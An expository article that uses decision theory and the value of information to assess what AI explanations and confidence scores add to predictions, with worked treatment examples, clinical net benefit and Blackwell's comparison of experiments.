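# What AI explanations can add beyond predictions: limits from the value of information

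## AI advice as a signal about an unknown state

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A hospital's model estimates whether a patient has a disease, and a doctor decides whether to treat. A bank's model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer decides whether to lend. The main part of the advice is a prediction, such as "sick". The advice may also include a confidence score, which is the probability the AI assigns to its prediction, and an explanation, which is output meant to show what the prediction is based on. An explanation might be a list of the symptoms that most affected the prediction, a few similar past patients, or a paragraph of reasons.

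Researchers expected explanations to improve decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an influential method for producing explanations and first illustrates it with a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge whether to trust the prediction.

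Experiments have mostly failed to show that explanations improve people's decisions beyond what predictions alone achieve. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people's accuracy with no AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. The prediction tended to help, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanation added anything. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that including an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues) observed that explanations had helped in earlier studies only where the AI alone beat both the human and the best team, so people would have done better still by copying the AI.

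Some evidence does favor explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But one of the gains it cites, from 82.5% to 88.5% accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis, came with AI assistance that included an explanation, so the explanation's effect can't be separated from the prediction's. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the pooled experiments and found that explanations tended to accompany good team results when participants learned the right answer after each case, and bad results when they did not. None of those experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so this is a correlation.

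To see why an explanation can add so little to a prediction, we need a precise account of how advice contributes to a decision.

### The decision problem

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, describes a decision using four elements. The state, s, is the fact about the world that determines which action is best, and nobody knows it when the decision is made. The decision-maker chooses an action, a, from the available options. The payoff, u(a, s), is the value of taking action a in state s. The prior, p(s), is the probability of state s before the decision-maker has any information about the particular case. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) defines these elements for experiments on AI advice, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies them to explanations.

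Take a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient. The state is "sick" or "healthy", and 30% of patients are sick.

| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | −5 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 |

If the patient is sick with probability p, treatment is worth on average

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is above zero only when p is above one third. A doctor who knows nothing but the 30% prior should therefore treat nobody, though only just: the average payoff from treating would be −0.5. The threshold comes from the payoffs alone. If needless treatment cost 10 instead of 5, it would rise to one half.

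A signal is anything statistically related to the state that the doctor observes before deciding, such as a thermometer reading or a colleague's opinion. AI advice can supply three signals: the prediction ŷ, the confidence score c and the explanation z. The features of the case, x, are the patient's record as the model reads it. They are also a signal, though the doctor may not have looked at them.

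To use a signal v, the doctor has to know how often each value of it goes with each state. That knowledge is the joint distribution p(v, s). Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each state once the signal is taken into account:

p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v).

The best action is the one with the highest average payoff under the posterior. An ideal reader is a decision-maker who knows the joint distribution, updates by Bayes' rule and always picks the best action. No doctor is an ideal reader, but the ideal reader is a benchmark because nobody limited to the same signals can do better on average.

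Hullman and colleagues stress that a decision should be judged by its expected payoff given the information available at the time, not by its outcome. A doctor who treats a patient with a 60% chance of being sick has decided well even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

### Calibration

Suppose the AI gives 40% of patients a 60% probability of being sick and the other 60% of patients a 10% probability. It predicts "sick" for the high-score group and "healthy" for the low-score group. Among 1,000 patients, the outcomes are as follows.

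| Score | Patients | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A score is calibrated if the outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases that receive a score of p. This score is calibrated because 240 of the 400 patients who scored 60% are sick, as are 60 of the 600 who scored 10%. Comparing the average score with the overall share of sick patients would not be enough to show this. Both are 30% here, but they would also both be 30% if 220 patients in the high group and 80 in the low group were sick, and then both scores would be wrong.

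Because the score is calibrated, a doctor who sees only the score can use it as the posterior. Treatment is worth 4 on average at a score of 60% and −3.5 at 10%, so the doctor should treat the high group and not the low group.

The score also gives more information than the predicted label alone. A patient with a score of 40% would get the label "healthy", since sickness is the less likely state, and a doctor who followed the label would not treat them. But treatment is the better choice, because 40% is above the one-third threshold.

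A calibrated score can still be imprecise. An AI that gave every patient 30% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. In the table, 160 healthy patients receive treatment and 60 sick ones go without, and the score does not distinguish them from the others in their group. A further signal could help do so, but it would change a decision only if it moved some patient's probability from 60% to below one-third, or from 10% to above it.

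### What explanations compute

LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces feature weights. It makes many altered copies of the case by deleting parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image, and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's coefficients are the weights the user sees, and LIME limits their number to keep the list readable. Because LIME fits the formula to the model's outputs, not to true outcomes, the weights describe how the model behaves near this case.

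*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives features weights, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The weights divide the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. In the treatment example the average score is 30%, so the weights for a patient with a score of 60% must add up to 30 points, perhaps 30 for a blood test, 10 for a fever and −10 for youth. The calculation needs the model, the case and a set of background data for the averages.

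Example-based explanations show other cases. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that take these cases directly from the training data. Some methods retrieve the past cases most similar to the new one, often measuring similarity by the internal values from which the model computes its output. Others show the nearest case with a different prediction, the training cases that influenced the model most, or prototypes of each class. Readers cannot always tell how the cases are similar. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think they were matched by colour when the model used shape. The explanation can include real outcomes, but these are past patients' outcomes, recorded before the new patient arrived.

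A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have altered the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a change for a model f, a case x and a desired output y′, they search for the altered case x′ that minimises

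λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The search raises λ until the output is near enough to y′. The preferred distance d adds up the changes in each feature, scaled by how much that feature typically varies, and favours answers that alter only a few features. In one example, a diabetes model would have given a woman a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. This describes how the model scores her, but does not show that changing her insulin would change her actual risk.

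Language models can also write reasons in ordinary prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model generates these reasons by the same process that generates its answers, with no access to a record of that process. They call the results highly plausible and "questionably faithful". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked five language models to predict how another model would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Across 18 explaining models, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the explaining model, all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation. This is decent evidence that written reasons carry information about the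 model, but the experiment did not test whether they carry information about the patient.

All these formats use the model, the case and stored data, but not the patient's actual condition. Their output can vary by chance, as when a language model words its reasons differently on a second run, but this variation is unrelated to the patient. Guo and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a function of the features and the prediction, z = E(x, ŷ), and prove that it adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both.

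### Three routes to a better decision

An explanation can help real doctors, who fall short of the ideal reader, by revealing an error, bringing out private knowledge, or making information easier to use.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate how an explanation can reveal an error, using a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model that learns this pattern looks accurate in testing but fails in use. The prediction alone doesn't reveal the problem, but a list of weights that includes the ID number does. A doctor who sees that a 60% score rests mainly on an ID number has reason to move back towards the 30% prior. Since 30% is below one third, the decision changes from treating to not treating.

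Private knowledge is information about the case that the person has and the model did not use. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient takes a drug that raises the blood value in question, and the record does not mention it. The doctor cannot tell from the score alone whether the drug matters. The SHAP weights let the doctor connect the drug to the score, because they show that the blood test contributed 30 of the 60 points. Discounting the test lowers the score to about 30%. This correction is rough, because the weights describe the model's output and not the patient's risk, but here it is enough to reverse the decision.

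An explanation can improve a doctor's decision even if it contains nothing that was not already in the patient record, because it can make the information easier to use. A doctor with ten minutes to read a long record will miss things that an ideal reader would absorb. Guo and colleagues model such a doctor as someone who receives a noisy version of the features. This doctor may find it easier to work out the probability of disease from the prediction and a short list of weights than from the whole record.

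All three routes depend on what the reader already knows. Guo and colleagues consider someone with no idea how either the features or the predictions relate to the state. That person can't tell whether an explanation should raise or lower their trust in the prediction, and would benefit only from a confidence score or another direct statement of how likely the prediction is to be right. Explanations can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' reasons persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

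### Single cases and other decisions

The puzzle about explanations concerns decisions about single cases, such as a patient or a loan, where the decision-maker has already seen the prediction. Explanations have other uses, each involving a different decision with its own state and payoffs. Wachter and colleagues focused on the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. When a rejected applicant is deciding whether to appeal, the unknown state may be whether the bank had the wrong income on file, and a counterfactual that mentions income shows the applicant what to check. Holding an organisation to account for its automated decisions raises similar questions.

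Repairing a model is another kind of decision. Guo and colleagues describe a developer who chooses among revised versions of the model, with accuracy on new data as the payoff. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which explanations were clearly useful for this purpose. Their classifier sorted internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. This told anyone deciding whether to deploy the classifier a great deal, regardless of whether it would have helped a person sort one more post.

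## How to calculate what a piece of advice is worth

The value of a piece of advice is the best average payoff a decision-maker can get with the advice minus the best they can get without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) as part of the economics of sampling, where the problem is whether more data is worth its cost. Ronald Howard's article "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. In *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* (1974), Ponssard already called the concept a cornerstone of decision analysis.

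### Perfect, sample and conditional information

Without any signal, the ideal reader picks the one action that does best under the prior. The average payoff is

R(∅) = max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).

In the treatment example that action is to treat nobody, so R(∅) = 0.

Now suppose a test always revealed the state. The doctor would treat the 30% of patients who are sick, at a payoff of 10 each, and leave the rest alone. The expected value of perfect information is the resulting gain:

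EVPI = Σ_s p(s) max_a u(a, s) − R(∅) = 3 − 0 = 3.

Here the choice of action comes inside the sum, because the doctor chooses after learning the state.

Real signals leave some doubt. With a signal V, the ideal reader picks the best action for each value v that might appear, and earns

R(V) = Σ_v p(v) max_a Σ_s p(s | v) u(a, s).

The expected value of sample information is R(V) − R(∅). The name comes from statistical sampling, but the formula works for any signal, including a confidence score. The doctor treats only the 40% of patients who score 60%. Treatment is worth 4 on average for these patients, so the score is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

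| What the doctor sees | Patients treated, out of 1,000 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The score | 400 | 1.6 |
| The true state | 300 | 3 |

An ideal reader can always ignore a signal, so the signal's value to that reader is never negative. That value is also never more than the value of perfect information.

That ceiling is easy to calculate, but an actual signal can be worth much less. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects a profit of $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. For $2 million it can buy a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. If the company cares only about average profit, perfect information is worth $3.96 million. The survey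 is worth only about $0.83 million by Bickel's formula, because the company would still drill after 84% of the possible results. That is less than the survey's price and, despite the correlation of 0.5, only about a fifth of the value of perfect information. A survey with a correlation of 0.625, a quarter higher, would be worth about 80% more.

An explanation usually arrives together with a prediction, so what matters is how much it adds. For an explanation z and a score c, this conditional value is

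R(c, z) − R(c).

In the treatment example, R(c) is 1.6, so no further information can add more than 1.4. The same subtraction applies to what people already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a better benchmark result makes an AI's signal more valuable by itself, but the person being advised depends on the joint value of that signal and their own. Similarly, some clinicians in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* saw little value in a system that repeats their own reasoning from the same variables.

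### When more detail is worth nothing

Suppose the doctor has seen the score but not the patient's record, so an explanation can still add information about the patient. Of the 400 patients who score 60%, half get an explanation that points mainly to a blood test, and 75% of them are sick. The other half get an explanation that points mainly to a fever, and 45% of them are sick. The explanation therefore separates patients with the same score into two groups whose risks differ by 30 percentage points.

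Treatment is worth 6.25 on average in the 75% group and 1.75 in the 45% group. Both risks are above the one-third threshold, so the doctor treats everyone in both groups, exactly as before. The average payoff is

0.2 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 1.6,

and the explanation is worth exactly 0.

On a graph of the best available payoff against the probability of sickness, the line is flat at 0 up to one third and then rises straight to 10. Ponssard defines the value of a signal as the average height of this line at the posteriors, minus its height at the prior. When a signal splits 60% into 75% and 45%, both posteriors are on the same straight segment as the prior, so the average height doesn't change and the signal is worth nothing. The average rises only when the posteriors fall on both sides of one third.

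In general, detail has value only if it can change the action, and even then the gain may be small. If the explanation split the 60% group into one half at 90% risk and another at 30%, the doctor would stop treating the lower-risk half. The explanation would still be worth only 0.1, because treating a patient with a 30% risk loses 0.5 on average.

The result depends on the payoffs. In the next table, the 75% and 45% groups stay the same and only the loss from treating a healthy patient changes.

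| Cost of needless treatment | Treatment threshold | Payoff with score | Payoff with score and explanation | Value of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 60% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 67% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation is worth most when the threshold is 60%, because a doctor with only the score is then indifferent between treating and not treating. Bickel reviews proofs of a similar pattern for other choices between two actions.

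Measuring accuracy instead of payoff can give the wrong answer. With the score alone, a doctor who labels each patient with the more likely state is right 78% of the time. The explanation raises this to 80%, because the 45% group now gets the label "healthy". An experiment that measured diagnostic accuracy would show an improvement. But a doctor who acted on the new labels would stop treating the 45% group, and with the original payoffs, the average payoff would fall from 1.6 to 1.25.

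The value of an explanation also depends on what the doctor already knows. Suppose the low-scoring patients all get a third kind of explanation. A doctor who saw only the explanations could tell the three groups apart and would gain 1.6, but a doctor who already had the scores would gain nothing from the explanations. The value of two signals together is therefore not always the sum of their separate values.

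### Subtracting the cost of reading

Reading takes time, so the net value of an explanation is

R(c, z) − R(c) − k,

where k is the cost of reading it, in the same units as the payoffs. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) handles a similar trade-off without a subtraction, for AI systems that can call for help. Help can cost delay, computation or human effort, so the aim is to limit how often a system misses help that would have been useful, while calling for it only when necessary.

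At the original payoffs the explanation is worth 0, so any time the doctor spends on it is a loss. If the loss from needless treatment is 10, the explanation is worth 0.2 per patient. Suppose reading each explanation takes time worth 0.3. A doctor who reads all of them has a net loss of 0.1 per patient. But the explanation never changes the decision for a patient who scores 10%, so the doctor can skip those. Reading only the other 400 takes time worth 0.12 per patient, averaged over all patients, and leaves a net gain of 0.08. This calculation fixes in advance what the doctor reads, whereas *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who choose how much more to find out after seeing the advice.

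*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes an early application built for NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. Flight engineers there watched pressures, temperatures and voltages in the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop, or redirect fuel to other engines. The computer already had all the data, and the problem was how much of it to display.

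Let E be the data already on display, e some additional data, and D everything the computer has. Let a*(E) be the best action for someone who sees only E. Horvitz and Barry define the expected value of revealed information as

EVRI = U(a*(E + e)) − U(a*(E)), where U(a) = Σ_s p(s | D) u(a, s).

The operator chooses an action using the display, but the formula calculates the value of that action using all the data. Displaying extra data has zero value if it would not change the action, and negative value if it would lead to a worse one. For example, a high pressure reading might lead an engineer to shut down an engine when other data, not on the screen, show that the sensor is faulty. Ordinary value of information can't be negative because it averages over everything the signal might show, whereas this formula applies to one known case.

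Their next step was to make the payoff depend on time, so that a fuller display delays the action and can lower its value. They then dropped the assumption that operators choose the best action. The expected value of displayed information uses the probability that the operator will take each action after seeing a given display:

EVDI = Σ_a p(a | E + e) U(a, t(E + e)) − Σ_a p(a | E) U(a, t(E)),

where t is the time needed to review the display and U(a, t) is the average payoff of taking action a after that delay. To estimate these probabilities, expert trainers took the full diagnostic model and removed the distinctions that a trainee would miss.

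An AI explanation poses the same problem, since the system already has the case data and someone has to decide which parts are worth a person's time. Horvitz and Barry used the simpler measure in a prototype that highlighted critical readings in color. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but don't compare decisions made with and without the highlighting.

### Clinical prediction models

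Medical researchers now make similar calculations for models that predict a patient's risk. Their usual measure is net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts needless ones at an exchange rate. For a treatment threshold r,

net benefit = (share of true positives) − (share of false positives) × r / (1 − r).

The threshold r determines how much a needless treatment counts relative to a correct one, because someone whose risk is exactly r should be indifferent about treatment. In the treatment example r is one third, so a needless treatment counts half as much as a correct one. The score's net benefit is therefore 0.24 − 0.16 × ½ = 0.16. Multiplying this by 10, the value of each correct treatment, gives the same 1.6 as before.

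*Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It assumes that more aggressive treatment is worthwhile when the risk of death is above 2%. In a sample of 500 American patients, when a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time. Using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone, so its advice was worth two extra correct treatments per 1,000 decisions. A model can distinguish patients well and still add little. This one added little because, compared with treating everyone, it changed the decision only for patients whose predicted risk was below 2%.

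With 500 patients, even that small gain was uncertain. The team resampled the data 10,000 times, and in 24.1% of the samples treating everyone did better than using the model. Knowing which policy was better would add 0.0005 to the expected net benefit. Across the more than 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that comes to about 400 more correct treatments a year. The decision is whether to adopt the model, and the unknown state is how well it works in a new population.

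A larger study would provide some of that knowledge. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) values data on another 1,000 patients at 0.00101 per decision, or 806 correct treatments a year, with diminishing returns for samples above 4,000. This is more than the earlier figure for perfect information, which is an upper limit only within a single analysis that starts from the same evidence.

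Guo and colleagues applied the calculation to AI explanations, using chest X-rays and the decision whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff was 1 for a biopsy when disease was present, 0 for a biopsy when it was absent, and 0.5 for no biopsy. The best use of the patient data would raise the average payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike. They then estimated the value of each type of explanation without an accompanying prediction. Similar past cases were worth more than LIME or SHAP weights, but every type fell well short of 0.12. These estimates don't measure how much the explanations would add to a prediction.

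### What the calculation requires

The analyst needs the joint distribution of signals and states, and in practice estimates it from past cases with known outcomes. This is hard when the signals are detailed. Every X-ray is unique, so a naive calculation could match each image to its own outcome and conclude that X-rays reveal the state perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new data. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, train one model to predict the state from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus the new signal. They then choose the best action under each model's probabilities and average the difference in payoff. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well calibrated the two models are.

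The analyst also needs payoffs, and doctors or patients may disagree about those. Analysts often handle this by calculating net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, describes this as an established method. A rough range is sometimes enough. If everyone agrees that the treatment threshold is between 20% and 40%, the explanation that separates the 75% and 45% groups is worth nothing.

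When even a range is hard to defend, *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends a worst-case analysis over proper scoring rules, which are payoffs that reward people for reporting their true probabilities. Any decision problem can be rewritten in this form, so the analyst can search many possible payoffs for the one that makes a signal least valuable. Sometimes one signal is at least as valuable as another under every payoff, so the analyst can rank the two without knowing the payoffs.

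## Ranking advice formats by Blackwell's comparison of experiments

A hospital often has to decide what its AI will display before it knows who will use the advice. Some doctors will treat at a 12% risk and others only at 60%, and one display has to work for all of them. The hospital would therefore benefit from knowing whether one format is at least as good as another whatever the payoffs. David Blackwell worked out exactly when this is true in "Comparison of Experiments" (1951) and "Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments" (1953). He used "experiment" to mean a signal, together with the probability of each of its values in each state.

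### Blackwell's theorem

A signal W is a garbling of a signal V if someone who sees only V could produce W by a fixed rule. The rule may involve chance, such as a coin toss, but it cannot look at the state. If G(v, w) is the probability that the rule turns the value v into w, then

p(w | s) = Σ_v p(v | s) G(v, w) for every state s.

G is a table of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1, and it must be the same for sick and healthy patients. Blackwell proved that V is at least as valuable as W to the ideal reader in every decision problem if and only if W is a garbling of V.

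One direction is easy to see. Suppose a colleague sees W and has a good rule for acting on it. A doctor who sees V can use G to produce a W and then apply the colleague's rule. The doctor will then treat sick patients as often as the colleague would, and healthy patients as often too. So the doctor can always match the colleague's average payoff, and may do better by using V directly.

Conversely, if W is not a garbling of V, then W is worth more than V in some decision problem. A random mixture of two garblings of V is also a garbling of V, so the garblings of V form a convex set. W's table of probabilities lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates the two. Dividing the surface's coefficients by the prior probability of each state gives the payoffs of a decision problem with one action for each value of W. In that problem, following W gives a higher expected payoff than any use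 of V.

G must not depend on the state. Guo and colleagues' informal version of the theorem requires only that some function map one signal's probabilities to the other's. That condition is too weak, because a function can turn any table of probabilities into the table of a perfect test. Their proof about explanations does use a rule that doesn't depend on the state, so their result still holds.

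Equivalently, V is at least as valuable as W in every problem exactly when V's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of W's, meaning that splitting some of W's posteriors into higher and lower ones with the same average gives V's posteriors. The earlier graph of the best available payoff shows why splitting can't hurt. Each action has a straight line on this graph, and the best payoff follows whichever line is highest, so it can only bend upwards. When a posterior is split, the average of the best payoffs at the new posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is therefore never below the best payoff at the original one.

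### A label, a coarse score and a fine score

An AI gives each of 1,000 patients one of three calibrated scores. The score is 90% for 200 patients, 30% for 200 and 10% for 600, so 300 are sick, as before. The probability of each score in each state is as follows.

| | Score 90% | Score 30% | Score 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Healthy | 2.9% | 20% | 77.1% |

The hospital could display less than this. A yes/no label would be "sick" for patients who score above 50% and "healthy" for the rest. A coarse score would merge the top two groups into one with a 60% risk and leave the others at 10%, which gives the two-valued score of the earlier example. Both formats are garblings of the fine score, with these matrices:

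| Fine score | Label "sick" | Label "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |

| Fine score | Coarse 60% | Coarse 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |

The entries are all 0 or 1 because neither format adds randomness. Applying the label's matrix to the table of probabilities shows that 40% of sick patients and 97.1% of healthy ones get the label "healthy". Of the 800 patients with that label, 120 are sick, so the posterior probability of sickness is 15%. After the label "sick", it is still 90%.

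The posteriors show the same relationship. Splitting the label's 15% group into a quarter at 30% and three quarters at 10% produces the fine score's posteriors, as does splitting the coarse score's 60% group evenly into 90% and 30%. The fine score is therefore at least as valuable as the label or the coarse score in every decision.

Neither the label nor the coarse score ranks above the other. Any mixture of the label's two groups has a risk of at least 15%, so no rule applied to the label can produce the coarse score's 10% group. Any mixture of the coarse score's groups has a risk of at most 60%, so no rule applied to the coarse score can produce the label's 90% group. By Blackwell's theorem, each format is therefore better than the other for some decision. The next table keeps the benefit of treating a sick patient at 10 and varies the harm of needless treatment.

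| Treatment threshold | Cost of needless treatment | No advice | Label | Coarse score | Fine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.36 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 30% | 4.29 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 33% | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

At a threshold of 12%, a doctor with the label treats everyone, because even the 15% group is above the threshold. The label is therefore worth nothing, while the coarse score identifies 600 patients whose risk is too low for treatment. At a threshold of one third, a doctor with the coarse score treats the 200 patients at 30%, at a small loss, while a doctor with the label doesn't. The two formats differ only in how they group these patients. The coarse score is better at every threshold between 10% and 30%, and the label is better at every threshold between 30% and 90%. They tie at all other thresholds.

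In every row, the fine score only equals the better of the other two. It can beat both when the doctor has more than two actions. Suppose treatment is worth 13 for a sick patient and −7 for a healthy one, and monitoring, a third option, is worth 8 and −2. The doctor should then monitor patients with risks between 20% and 50% and treat those above 50%. The average payoff is 2.2 with the label, 2.0 with the coarse score and 2.4 with the fine score. Only the fine score lets the doctor treat the patients at 90%, monitor those at 30% and leave the rest alone.

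A display can also lose information through random errors. If the screen showed the wrong label 10% of the time, regardless of the patient's condition, the posteriors would move from 90% and 15% to about 67% and 17%. At a threshold of one third, the average payoff would fall from 1.7 to 1.31. An explanation computed from the patient's record is likewise a garbling of that record.

### Testing the order in data

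Nobody can check every decision problem, but when the state has only two values it is enough to check one problem for each threshold. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, set out the problems to use, which are V-shaped scoring rules. Let p be the reported probability of sickness, and let s be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. For a threshold μ of at most one half, the rule pays

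½ + ½ (s − μ) / (1 − μ) if p > μ,

½ − ½ (s − μ) / (1 − μ) if p ≤ μ.

For higher thresholds the two states swap roles. At a threshold of one third, a report above the threshold earns 1 if the patient is sick and 0.25 if healthy, and a report below it earns 0 and 0.75. Going from the low report to the high one therefore gains 1 for a sick patient and loses 0.5 for a healthy one. This is the original choice between treating and not treating, with the gain of 10 and the loss of 5 both divided by 10. If the reported probability is correct, the average payment is

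½ + |p − μ| / (2(1 − μ)),

which forms a V on a graph, with its point at μ.

Every other decision is a mixture of these V-shaped rules. The best-payoff graph of a decision bends wherever the best action changes. Hu and Wu, following earlier work, break this graph into V shapes and give more weight to those at sharper bends. The graph for the monitoring example bends at 20% and 50%, so it combines two V's. The breakdown also leaves a straight line, which adds the same amount for every signal because the average posterior always equals the prior. A signal that does at least as well under every V-shaped rule therefore does at least as well in every decision.

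To run the test, an analyst takes past cases with known outcomes and estimates the posterior after each value of each signal. The analyst then plots the average payment for each signal at many thresholds between 0 and 1. If one signal's curve is never below the other's, that signal is Blackwell more informative. If the curves cross, as those of the label and the coarse score do at 30%, neither signal is Blackwell more informative than the other. With few cases, chance can make two close curves cross.

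Guo and colleagues used this test to compare how much each of five AI models that detect heart problems in chest X-rays would add to the radiologists' reports. Under a single payoff function, VisionTransformer was slightly ahead of the other models. A lead that narrow could easily reverse under other payoffs, so it makes sense to check it at every threshold.

The worst-case analysis that Guo and colleagues recommend for explanations can also use these rules. But if the thresholds run from 0% to 100%, a signal's lowest value is always 0, because a doctor with a threshold of 0% would treat everyone regardless of the signal. The worst case is therefore informative only over a range of thresholds that doctors might actually hold. Restricting the range can also settle a comparison that Blackwell's order leaves open. In a hospital where every threshold is between 30% and 90%, the label is at least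 as good as the coarse score for every doctor there.

### Scores that people take at face value

Blackwell's comparison assumes an ideal reader, to whom miscalibration makes no difference. If only 20% of patients who score 40% are sick, the ideal reader treats a score of 40% as a 20% risk. Most doctors don't know the true rate and may believe the score.

The harm from trusting a miscalibrated forecast depends on the decision. In an example from Hu and Wu, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. Both forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing by trusting them, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. Someone with a threshold of 30% does lose, because they carry an umbrella on all the 40% days, when the actual chance of rain is only 20%.

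Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most that correcting a score could add to the average payoff in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is zero only if the score is perfectly calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states the condition in terms of regret: a score is calibrated exactly when nobody who relies on it alone could gain in any decision by switching to a different action at some value of the score.

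This loss compares a score with its own corrected version, but a hospital choosing between two products has to compare two different scores, which may be miscalibrated in different ways. *Measuring Informativeness Gap of (Mis)Calibrated Predictors* (Feng and Tang, 2025) extends Blackwell's comparison to this case. It defines the informativeness gap of score A over score B as the largest advantage in average payoff that A has over B in any decision, when people take both scores at face value. Larger stakes would make any advantage larger, so the definition includes only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two states.

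To calculate the gap, let y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not. For each threshold t, let H(t) be the average over all cases of t − y, with cases that score above t counting as 0. Their formula then simplifies to

gap(A over B) = 2 max_t [H_A(t) − H_B(t)].

For two calibrated scores, the gap of A over B is 0 exactly when B is at least as informative as A in Blackwell's sense. Suppose the hospital displays the label as a score of 90% or 15%. The label's gap over the coarse score is 0.12, at a threshold of 60%, and the coarse score's gap over the label is 0.06, at a threshold of 15%. Both gaps are positive, so neither format is better for every decision. The label isn't twice as good just because its gap is twice as large, since each gap describes only the decision most favourable to that format.

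Feng and Tang illustrate miscalibration with forecasts for a place where it rains on half of all days. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster gives 0% or 100% on most days and is always right on those days. On the rest, it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, and 51% when the true chance is 49%. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but people who rely on it do at least as well in every decision as people who rely on the constant forecast.

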